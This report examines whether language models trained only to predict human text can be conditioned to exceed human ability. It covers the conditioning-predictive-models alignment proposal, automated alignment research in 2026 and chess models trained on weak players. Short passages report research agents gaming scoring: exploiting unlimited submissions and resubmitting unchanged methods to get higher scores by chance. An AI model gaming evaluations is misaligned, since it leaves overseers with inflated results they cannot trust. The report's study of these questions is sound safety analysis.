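# Can a Model That Predicts Human Writing Be Conditioned to Exceed Human Ability?

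## Why a predictor of human writing might be limited to human ability

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by humans. The result is called a base model. Companies then usually train the base model further, on people's ratings of its answers or on problems with checkable solutions. The chatbots and coding agents in everyday use have generally had this second stage of training. A model without it is a pure predictor, meaning that it has been trained only to predict recorded data.

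Some AI safety researchers see a case for training a model only to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that prediction is a simple enough goal that a model might end up with it rather than one nobody intended. It proposes getting useful work out of such a model by having it predict what trustworthy people would write. The usual objection is that this throws away most of what makes advanced AI valuable, because a model that only gives what people would have written can't do better than people and will lose to rivals built without the restriction. This is a worry about performance competitiveness, meaning whether a safe method, if it works, yields a system as capable as its rivals.

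### Prediction training and conditioning

The network is trained to predict text one token at a time. Given the text up to some point, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce that penalty, and repeats this over a vast number of tokens.

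This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match what people write, whether or not what they write is true. Suppose 70 per cent of writers give the same wrong answer to a question and 30 per cent give the right one. A model that assigns the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gets an average penalty of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). A model that assigns 0.99 to the right answer gets an average of 3.23, because it assigns only 0.01 to the answer found in 70 per cent of the texts. So a network could contain everything it needs to answer correctly and still get a higher penalty for giving the right answer more often than writers do.

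A program generates text from the trained model by drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Conditioning means first fixing an observation, such as a prompt, label, or date, and then sampling according to the model's probabilities given that observation. For example, opening the text with a law firm's letterhead makes legal prose likely.

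A good predictor has to infer a lot from a small cue. Hubinger and colleagues compare the training data to the view from a camera. To predict the next frame, a model needs some idea of what is outside the frame and might enter it. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which people post about events in the world and those posts are scraped and filtered into training text. If we condition the model on a researcher starting a project and ask for the outcome a year later, it has to infer what happened during that year. It also has to infer earlier events from later ones. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday.

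A user can condition the model only on observations, not directly on facts. For example, it's easy to condition on a page that contains the words "verified proof", but to condition on the proof being valid, the user needs an observation that makes its validity likely.

### The objection in premises

The human distribution is the range of texts that people would produce in a given situation, each with its probability. With that term the objection looks like this:

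1. In a given situation, a well-trained predictor produces each text about as often as people in that situation would write it. Its output follows the human distribution.
2. People write only what people are able to write.
3. Conditioning changes the situation, and so changes which human texts are likely. It does not add texts from outside the human range.
4. Therefore, whatever the condition, the output is no better than what people could have written themselves.

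People tend to state the argument more loosely in conversation. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes a housewarming party where a guest suggested that language models can't exceed human intelligence and knowledge because they learn from text that humans wrote. This version conflates the claim that the predictor itself can be no more capable than the people it predicts with the claim that its output can be no better than theirs. The premises above support only the claim about output, but most of the well-known replies are directed at the claim about the predictor.

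### Predicting people is harder than being one

The best-known of those replies is Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Writing an entry is easy, since the writer can pick 83 and 97, multiply them, and put the product, 8,051, first. But a predictor reading from left to right sees 8,051 before the primes and must factor it to know what comes next. If the primes had several hundred digits, the list would still be easy to write, but predicting it would be practically impossible. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT model to manage that. He uses the example to show that a predictor may need more ability than the source of the text.

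His other examples are closer to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment showed, which the researchers could observe without having to predict it. A news story reports an event that perhaps nobody could have predicted. People spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict on the fly. People also make mistakes, which a good predictor has to predict. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (*AGI Friday* newsletter, 2026) retells an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, which the doctor notes down. A model that reliably predicts "fever" before reading that far must have learned something about the disease that the doctors don't know.

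All this seems right as an account of what the training goal rewards, but commenters on Yudkowsky's post questioned whether real models become that capable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that a predictor could become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction is much evidence about a model that is nowhere near perfect. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption. That makes the game harder, in a sense, than proving Fermat's last theorem, yet a player who wins a third of the time has shown no talent. Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, argued similarly that an observer can learn very little about people's abilities from their wish to predict winning lottery numbers.

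Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. Knowing the training goal isn't enough to tell. He suggested asking the model directly for the outcome of a news story, then asking it for the text of a person reasoning step by step about that outcome. If the second forecast is better, then a good part of the model's ability consists of copied human reasoning, which works for the model for the same reasons that it works for people. He thought each method would do better in some respects, since models pick up tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack, but that copying human steps was the more useful way to apply models to most economically relevant tasks. In the limit, the copying would add almost nothing, but he expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so he left the question to experiment.

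The objection does not depend much on how the experiment comes out. If the useful thinking is copied human reasoning, the model's ability is probably near the human level, and so is its output. If the model instead does much better thinking internally in order to predict human text accurately, a request for what a person would say still produces what a person would say, including the errors. Yudkowsky himself compares this to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make, and who then makes those mistakes on stage. She is less error-prone than her character, but her performance doesn't give the audience the right answers.

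So Yudkowsky's argument refutes the party guest's claim but leaves the numbered version mostly intact. Later reviewers on the forum LessWrong read *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* as saying that the prediction goal keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, which Yudkowsky's critics could largely accept. One reviewer added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, since developers now also train their models on human feedback and synthetic data. That's a fair point about commercial models, but not about a proposal whose purpose is to leave out the extra training.

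### The case for a natural stopping point

*On the future of language models* (Cotton-Barratt, 2023) argues that base models are good at writing poetry or explaining physics because they emulate people who are good at it, so their progress should slow as their outputs approach the best human performance. Cotton-Barratt therefore rejects, for base models, the common argument that nothing is special about the human level and that a technology approaching it quickly will probably pass it. On his view, it is a mistake in principle to extrapolate the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-4 into the far superhuman range. He allows that further training, and software built around the model, could take it higher.

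A reader replied under the LessWrong copy of the essay that the claim depends entirely on the training data. A network of the same design trained on the output of weather stations will learn to continue that output with an accuracy that has no particular connection to how well people forecast weather data. The same is true of server logs, error reports from crashed programs, and DNA sequences.

This reply weakens the premises more than Yudkowsky's does, because human text is full of such material. Premise 2, that people write only what people are able to write, doesn't specify when they are able to write it. The doctor could write "fever" after reading the thermometer, but not the day before. If a model predicts the word from the first day's notes, its output is both a typical human sentence and a forecast that no human could have made. So where people report what they have seen, output can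 follow the human distribution exactly and still beat anything people could have said beforehand. Where they write what they have worked out for themselves, such as an argument, a plan or a proof, no observation supplies the answer, and Cotton-Barratt's reasoning still applies. Much of the work that people hope to get from a safe predictor is of this second kind.

### Four ways to be better than humans

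Even for reasoning, the meaning of "no better than people" depends on which people are meant, and Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, is unusually careful about this. He found little earlier discussion of whether imitation limits a model to human ability. One exception was Bowman (2023), who argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that human performance on a task is not an upper bound for these models. Cunningham summarises Bowman's two reasons: models train on far more text than any person sees, and they often get additional training by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people find helpful without anyone having to demonstrate them. Only the first reason applies to a model trained solely to predict text.

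In Cunningham's formal model, several people and a computer answer a set of questions that have true answers. He scores each of them by mean squared error, which is the squared gap between answer and truth, averaged over the questions. He uses these scores to define four standards for the computer, which he labels weak, medium, strong and super-strong.

A small example shows how they differ. There are two questions, and the true answer to both is 100. Person A answers 100 to the first and 120 to the second, while Person B answers 120 to the first and 100 to the second. In the table, a is the true answer to a question, xᵢ is person i's answer, m is the number of people, and E is the average over questions.

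| The computer must do at least as well as | Error to match | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| the average person (weak) | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − xᵢ)²] | 200 |
| the averaged answer (medium) | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ xᵢ)²] | 100 |
| the best person (strong) | minᵢ E[(a − xᵢ)²] | 200 |
| the best person on each question (super-strong) | E[minᵢ (a − xᵢ)²] | 0 |

Each person is exactly right once and off by 20 once, so each has an error of (0 + 400)/2 = 200. That is the figure for the average person, and for the best person as well, since A and B tie. Averaging their answers gives 110 on both questions, which is off by 10 each time, for an error of 100. On the super-strong standard the computer competes with A on the first question and with B on the second, and there the error is 0. (In the formula as Cunningham prints it, the last standard takes the smallest signed gap, which would pick −20 over 0 and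 give 400. His description of it as the error of the best human by question calls for the smallest gap in absolute size.)

Cunningham points out that either the medium or the strong standard can be the harder one to meet. In this example, the averaged answer beats the best person. If A had said 100 both times and B had said 120 both times, the best person's error would be 0 and the averaged answer's error would still be 100.

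Now suppose a pure predictor has learned from A and B, who have each written about both questions equally often, and nothing in the prompt shows who is writing. The predictor will answer 100 half the time and 120 half the time. Sampled once, it has an expected squared error of 200 on each question, the same as the average person's, which is an instance of premise 1. To reach 110 and a squared error of 100, someone must average many samples or otherwise make the output less variable than the people's answers, and the gain then comes from errors that cancel.

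The outcome changes if people write only about what they know. If A writes only about the first question and B only about the second, the training text contains only the answer 100. The predictor then gives 100 both times, and its error is 0, which is lower than that of any single person in the example. Cunningham believes that language models work as well as they do largely because of this habit. He conjectures that if everyone wrote about everything, a model would blend their opinions and do worse than the specialists on their own subjects.

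He lists five ways an imitator can beat the people it imitates: less noise, specialisation across all fields at once, interpolation between what different people know, better priors, and the use of tacit knowledge. As an example of better priors, a model gives the position of Venus more accurately when it writes an observer's report than when it answers a question about it. He thinks less noise and wider specialisation are easily enough to meet the weak, medium and strong standards, but the super-strong standard needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge.

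So the objection is false as a claim about the average person, or even the best single person, because a model with a specialist's answer to every question beats both. The serious version is that a predictor can't do better than the best available human answer. Repeating that answer for every question would already meet Cunningham's super-strong standard, because his definitions count a tie as success. To do better than a tie, the model must be right, or at least closer, where everyone else is wrong. When he wrote, Cunningham had not come up with a clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. *AGI Friday*'s 2026 post mentions a possible one, the unit distance problem in mathematics, where an AI applied an idea from a different subfield. But leading models of 2026 have had a lot of training beyond prediction, so a success of that kind is weak evidence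 about what prediction alone can do.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these standards. First, on some tasks people define the truth. For example, a sentence means what its readers take it to mean, so a model can hardly understand it better than all of them. Second, all four standards compare the computer with people who answer separately. A group of very good researchers with five years to work together would be harder to beat than any standard in the table.

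### How far conditioning can reach

Premise 3 was that conditioning selects from the human range and adds nothing to it. The elementary probability behind this premise also lets us calculate how much selection can achieve.

Let A now stand for the event that a text contains something worth having, say a valid proof of a certain theorem. Let C be the event that the text carries a certain mark, such as a label, a journal's name or an author's reputation. By the definition of conditional probability,

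P(A | C) = P(A and C) / P(C).

A text that has both the proof and the mark has, in particular, the proof. So P(A and C) can't exceed P(A), and therefore

P(A | C) ≤ P(A) / P(C).

Suppose that people who attempt the theorem would write a valid proof once in 10⁹ attempts, and that one text in 10⁴ carries the mark. Then conditioning on the mark yields a valid proof at most once in 10⁵ samples, and it reaches that rate only if every valid proof carries the mark. If only one valid proof in ten carries it, the rate falls to once in 10⁶ samples.

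A mark C can multiply the chance of a good text by at most 1/P(C), so a common mark can't raise that chance much, however flattering it is. For example, conditioning on "By a leading expert" still leaves the model unlikely to produce a proof that leading experts almost never find.

A rare mark does not have this limitation, and typing one into a prompt takes no extra work. For the proof to turn up in half of all samples, the mark must appear on no more than two texts in 10⁹, making it about as rare as the proof itself. But P(C) counts every text with the mark, including those without a valid proof. Some people mistakenly claim to have proved famous conjectures, and novelists write about characters who prove them. If such people put the mark on one text in 10⁷, the chance of a valid proof given the mark is at most 1 per cent, and an accurate predictor will produce fiction and error in at least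 99 per cent of samples. Conditioning on validity itself would avoid this problem, but the predictor can be conditioned only on observations, which here are outward signs of validity.

Even a low rate can be useful. At one in 10⁵, it takes 100,000 samples on average to get one proof, and someone may well be willing to pay for that if a computer can check proofs automatically. But then the checker does much of the selecting, using information that no mark in the text contains. No such checker exists for a research plan or a philosophical argument.

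The inequality holds for any probabilities, including the model's own, which determine what it produces when sampled. It sets a limit based on human ability only if we add premise 1, that the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people would write things. Training enforces this match fairly strictly for common kinds of text but barely at all for very rare ones. Suppose people would write the proof once in 10⁹ attempts and the model gives it a probability of one in 10⁶, a thousand times too high. This mismatch adds only about a millionth of a unit to the model's penalty per text, on the same scale as the 0.61 and 3.23 above, and no realistic amount of training data would reliably correct it. Given the mark that one text in 10⁴ carries, the upper limit on the proof's probability is then one in 100, instead of the one in 10⁵ that human frequencies would give.

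The error could also go the other way. The training data contain no proofs of a theorem that nobody has proved, so the probability that the model assigns to a valid proof depends on how it generalises from the mathematics in its training data. That probability could be well above the rate at which mathematicians would find the proof, or so far below it that no mark anyone thinks of will get the model to produce the proof.

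## Predicting a team of alignment researchers

In their 2023 proposal, Hubinger and colleagues accept most of the objection. They agree that a predictor held to human authors can give nothing beyond what people could produce, but they dispute how restrictive that is. They think the limit may be high enough for the job they have in mind if "people" can mean a large group of very able researchers with years to work.

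### What the predictor would write

That job is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A user conditions the model on observations that would normally accompany good human research, then reads the output. The authors use alignment research only as an example and expect the same method to apply to other equally difficult tasks.

The authors tried a toy version on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family, at temperature zero, which always picks the likeliest token. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what a document with that title would contain. When the authors put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model produced an introduction that promised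 a full solution and listed the parts to come. The introduction contains no solution, and the authors say they don't know whether it was the model's best attempt. Text-davinci-003 had also been trained further after learning to predict text. The same prefix did not seem to work on the base model davinci, and that result is more relevant because the proposal is about pure predictors.

For future models, they imagine conditioning on much richer observations, such as the view from a camera pointed at a researcher's desk. Another observation might be a textbook that was not posted on 1 April, is still online several days later, has detailed technical reviews and carries cryptographically signed endorsements from alignment researchers. If every training document comes with its date and web address, the user can set those too. These details are meant to exclude jokes and fiction that share a title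 with a real textbook. In terms of the inequality above, each added observation makes the mark C rarer, and it helps only if it removes a larger share of the worthless texts than of the good ones. Signed endorsements probably do that, but they also favour any text that convinces reviewers, even if it is wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues choose to restrict the method to human authors for safety. As AI systems improve, it becomes more likely that an AI wrote any outstanding piece of research, and a predictor conditioned on such a piece may write what that AI would write, whatever its aims. In the numbered objection, the limit exists for a different reason, which is that the predictor has nothing better than human text to offer. Hubinger and colleagues think a capable predictor might well offer something better if asked for work beyond any human society, but would do so by predicting an AI.

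### How high the ceiling is

The authors consider both performance competitiveness and implementation competitiveness, meaning how hard a system is to build compared with its rivals, for instance in computing power or data. On performance, they concede that because they avoid predicting AIs, their method covers only tasks that some conceivable group of humans could perform and does not scale indefinitely.

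They set the limit, which they call the max human level, well above what a typical person would write. It covers any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Careful conditioning should extend the range of safe requests from the median human's ability towards that level. They hope the first transformative language models, those powerful enough to change the world drastically, will still have abilities below it. The method would then have to work only temporarily, as long as it produced the research developers need to align the next models, which will be above that level.

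A predictor can show a team achieving less than the team could. Suppose that twenty excellent researchers have a 1 in 50 chance of solving a certain problem within five years. On a natural reading, the solution is within the max human level, but a predictor conditioned only on the team's final report will describe a failure or a partial result in 49 out of 50 samples. Someone then has to recognise the successful sample or find an observation that reliably accompanies success. Perfect conditions are also rare in the historical record. Real teams lose members and funding, and an accurate predictor will include such setbacks unless the user's observations make them unlikely.

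Hubinger and colleagues also give a rule for how much to ask for. The user lists conditionals from most to least probable, measures the quality of the output for each, and stops when it no longer improves. The list might run from a solid workshop paper to a prize-winning paper, a paper that founds a new subfield, and a full solution to alignment. If quality rises up to the prize-winning paper and then levels off, the user should ask for the prize-winning paper. Less probable conditionals would not improve the output, because the model has reached the limit of its ability, and they would make an AI author more likely. By this rule, nobody should ask for a full solution to alignment until a model can produce one.

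The rule needs a measure of quality, and getting one is a large part of the difficulty in alignment research. Quality can also level off for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. A rarer mark may bring in more fiction and error, as with the false proofs in the last section, when a different conditional would have drawn out better work. A user who stops there loses performance but not safety. Stopping too late is worse. If a model's abilities exceed the maximum human level, its output may keep improving as the requests become more extreme, because the predicted author is now an AI, and the user gets no signal to stop. The rule therefore protects a user only while the model is still below that level, which the rest of the plan also depends on.

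### Losses below the ceiling

Even for tasks well within human ability, an agent might get more out of the same network than a predictor would. An agent here is a model that chooses its outputs to reach a goal. Agents can plan over long periods, but so can people, so a predictor can plan by predicting people who plan. The authors still see some disadvantages to using a predictor.

The first concerns how the network uses its limited computation for each token. An agent might learn to use it on whatever matters most for its goal. Predicted humans can't help with this, since they know nothing about the network that is predicting them. The authors reply that any competent predictor must already manage its computation. To predict tomorrow's posts on a research forum, for example, it can't model the whole world in equal detail. They accept that this puts a goal-directed process inside the predictor,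 and that someone must then make sure it has the right goal, which they think is achievable. The reply is persuasive, but it shows only that the network will use its computation for accurate prediction. This can differ from what good research needs, for example because exact wording matters more for prediction than for research.

The training penalty counts every token, including choices of synonym, punctuation and layout that don't affect the value of the work. If a model that gave two synonyms equal odds learns that an author prefers one of them 60 per cent of the time, its average penalty for that word falls by 0.02. If it gave two candidates for a step in a proof equal odds and becomes certain of the correct one, its penalty falls by 0.69. Learning about 34 such word preferences therefore reduces the penalty as much as learning the one step that decides whether the proof works, and a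 long paper may have far more than 34 such word choices.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the resulting loss to be small. Details of wording are easier to predict than the content of a difficult argument, so a model uses up the gains from wording early, and more of its later improvement has to come from content. The user can also choose a conditional that makes the format and the author's voice obvious, which leaves less to predict. This seems easy to do and likely to help, provided that the network can shift computation from predicting wording to predicting content.

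Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about how a model divides up a problem. Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. The authors give two reasons for this. The steps make it more likely that the predicted writer is a good reasoner, and they split one hard prediction into several easier ones, which gives the model more computation to work with. Predicting a human reasoner brings both benefits, but the human will choose steps that suit a human. Someone might set aside a month to read two hundred papers, which a model can take in quickly, and then do in one line a piece of spatial reasoning that the model gets wrong.

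They suggest conditioning on people whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the model's, though this makes it more likely that the predicted person is actually an AI. Alternatively, the model could predict people whose explicit task is to divide the work for an AI. That keeps the writer human but puts AI systems into the predicted world, which the authors also consider risky, though perhaps less so. They conclude that the problem is serious overall.

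Some evidence from 2026 supports them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave an open research problem to teams of agents built on Claude, Anthropic's model. In preliminary experiments, workflows prescribed by humans often constrained the agents needlessly and made their results worse, though the paper gives no figures for this. But a team of nine agents made faster progress and reached a better final result when humans gave each agent its own research direction than when all nine chose freely. So the harm seems to come from human procedures, as we would expect from the 2023 argument. However, these agents had training beyond prediction and may have developed working habits that a pure predictor would not have.

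Another limitation, which matters more for chatbots than for research, is that a model predicting a helpful human will claim to be human when asked. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting people pretending to be AIs, or having a second model rewrite the answers, but they note that either arrangement might be strange enough to make the first model predict an AI instead of a human.

### What training after prediction adds

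The case for competitiveness assumes that a model's abilities come mostly from prediction training. In 2023 developers spent the vast majority of their computing power on that training, and Hubinger and colleagues guessed that later training mostly directs abilities the model already has. If the later training leaves the model a predictor and merely fixes a particular conditional, their method would be a more careful version of what the industry was already doing. But the later training might turn the model into something other than a predictor, and a developer who followed the proposal would then have to give up that training or change it substantially. They did not know when reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of later training at the time, had which effect.

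If later training creates new abilities, the base model lacks them and no conditional will bring them out. If it only directs abilities the base model already has, a conditional about humans may or may not bring them out.

The problem that Wen's agents worked on bears on this. A small, weak model labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn the task from those labels alone. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

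(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of the same student trained on correct labels − weak teacher's score).

The student was a base model with four billion parameters, the teacher had half a billion, and the main task was to judge which of two chat answers people prefer. If the teacher scores 60 and the student would reach 80 with correct labels, a student that reaches 70 has recovered half of the gap. The agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. A poor teacher can't have taught the student to do nearly as well as correct labels would have, so the student probably had most of the ability from its earlier training. However, the agents could submit answers to the scoring service as often as they liked, and some exploited this, so the scores may partly reflect information about the test. The task was also only a choice between two options.

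In a second result, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 that created training data for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The data targeted ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to manipulative requests. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 per cent. Published training recipes for openly available models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more. So little data seems unlikely to teach a model much that it couldn't do before, so the result fits the 2023 guess. But the early version had already had some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, and a model can stop deceiving people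 without becoming able to do more.

No one has publicly tested the assumption for the hardest abilities, such as long research projects and new proofs. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems "in less than a month of training". The report doesn't specify the kind of training. A fair test would give the model the same problems before and after its reinforcement learning, but no one has published such a comparison for this model. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones easier to reach. The 2023 guess therefore looks sound for conduct and simple judgements but unproven for research ability, where the proposal depends on it most.

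Even if the guess is right throughout, conditioning the model to predict human authors may not produce an ability that reinforcement learning does. A likely example is dividing a problem in a way that suits the model. The base model may have every element of this skill, but no human author would combine them that way.

Implementation is less of a worry because companies generally build their products from a base model, which is already a predictor. The proposal also requires care in choosing safe conditionals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that "predict a human researcher" may be a simpler target than the helpful, harmless and honest assistant that companies try to create.

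### Automated research in 2026

The plan also assumes that the abilities available to developers are still below the max human level. The evidence on this comes from models that have had further training, use tools and often work in groups, rather than from pure predictors of humans. Their results show the level of capability the proposal has to match to be competitive, but very little about what conditioning a predictor would achieve.

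Anthropic announced the weak-to-strong study in *Automated Alignment Researchers* in April 2026. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on tests of mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

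Chen and colleagues made a broader comparison in August, which Anthropic's blog presents under the more confident title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents looked for training methods to reduce each of the ten bad behaviours in small models. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

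The authors don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. The max human level is a much higher standard. Thirty ideas at eight hours each took at most 240 hours of work, while the same 28 people working full time for five years, at 2,000 hours a year, would put in 280,000. The agents therefore beat ideas produced with less than a thousandth of that effort, and people with five years could also run experiments.

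The agents also relied heavily on what people had already written. Ninety-eight per cent of the methods they proposed against flattery built on one published approach. Without the initial survey of the literature, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the distance to a perfect score instead of 29.4 per cent, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no measurable difference. A predictor of human researchers would have the same literature to draw on, so its disadvantage on a task like this might be modest. However, the task was convenient because a computer could score every attempt, which allowed the agents to try hundreds of ideas.

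OpenAI's figures also suggest that research agents remain below the ceiling. In September the company reported that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. That number measures how much the agents run and is little evidence of the value of their work. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and it calls them preliminary. If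 they are roughly right, its agents are a long way from replacing a strong team over five years.

In 2026, Sonnet 5 trained the early version of Opus 4.8, so a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, as Hubinger and colleagues had hoped a predictor would. But Sonnet 5 acted as an agent, the kind of system their proposal was meant to avoid. Agents also need monitoring. In the main experiments, where the agents ran on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeated submissions of an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

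### Mathematics

Results in mathematics give more reason to doubt the assumption. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. The Week's *Proof* reports that the proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the model behind them had tried about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

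Three more announcements followed on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes them as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a proof that the Yang–Mills theory of physics exists in the mathematician's sense. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof, so outsiders can't yet judge it. The Navier–Stokes proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

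It is hard to say whether any of this exceeds the max human level. Mathematicians went ninety years without a solution, but the standard is what a group of the best could do in five years working on nothing else, and nobody has tested that. In hours alone, the Navier–Stokes effort would fit within that standard. It used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, which is about what 88 people would work in five years. But an agent's hour is very different from a mathematician's. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the problem for months and say that the new proof took from their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If they were close, the solution was perhaps within human reach, but they were using an OpenAI model too.

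The October results raise the same difficulty. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a person who had obtained the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get an instant Fields Medal. This compares the result with the best human work but doesn't put it out of human reach. The number of results doesn't settle the matter either, because the definition sets no limit on the size of the group, and a large enough group could work on hundreds of problems at once. The max human level is set so high, and is so hard to measure, that a developer might pass it without noticing, which is a practical defect in a proposal that stops being safe at that point.

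Competing systems may also surpass a human predictor well before the max human level. Experts had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a predictor conditioned on complexity theorists at work would probably write papers that assume it in nearly every sample. To get a disproof, the user would have to condition on someone having found one. An accurate predictor would then have to weigh the chance that a human had found a correct disproof against the many ways that person could be mistaken.

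## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

A predictor of complexity theorists would repeat any mistake that most of them share. But people often make different mistakes, and a model trained only to predict them may then do better than any of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in chess, where skill is easy to measure. The title refers to a model scoring higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data. Such a model meets Cunningham's strong standard, which a tie would also satisfy.

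### Learning from weak players

Lichess, a free online chess server, publishes its games and rates players on the Glicko-2 scale, where the average player is at about 1500. Zhang and colleagues started with the roughly one billion games played there between January and October 2023, and trained separate models on games whose players were rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. These models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, each have 50 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

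The models learned chess purely from text. Each game was a string such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", which they predicted one character at a time. The text included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. During play, a model could write an illegal move, and it lost the game if it failed to write a legal one in five attempts.

To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each ChessFormer play 100 games against each of three weakened settings of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. They had rated these settings at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 by having them play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots, neural networks trained to imitate human players of particular ratings. They repeated the test at temperatures from 0.001, where the model nearly always picks the most likely option, to 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities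 unchanged.

At temperature 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 per cent, so ChessFormer 1000 would easily beat the best players it had learned from. The two models passed the rating caps on their training data only at low temperatures, and ChessFormer 1500 did not pass its cap at any temperature.

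These ratings depend on a chain of imperfect comparisons, from people to Maia to Stockfish to the ChessFormers. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind Maia, found that weakened Stockfish doesn't play much like a weak human. But an error of 450 points seems unlikely, and there is earlier evidence of the same effect. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, say the idea for the study came from the weakest Maia bot, which learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200 yet plays at around 1500. According to the Maia team's paper, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely, without looking ahead, so it is in effect always at temperature zero.

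### Why an exact predictor only scores the average

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, a perfect predictor sampled at its own probabilities can't outscore the best expert it learned from (Proposition 1). This is a precise version of the objection from the start of this report.

Suppose there are k experts. For every position x in the training data, one of them, drawn at random with equal chances, supplies the move y. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that expert i plays y in position x. With unlimited data, the predictor that minimises the training penalty gives each move its average probability:

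f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x).

Each move has a value r(x, y). A player's score R is the expected value of the moves it makes, averaged over the test positions. The proof then runs as follows:

1. In a given position, the model's expected value is the sum, over all moves, of each move's value times its probability.
2. That probability is the average of the experts' probabilities, so the model's expected value is the average of the experts' expected values.
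3. This is true in every position, so it is also true of the scores: R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ).
4. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so R(f̂) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

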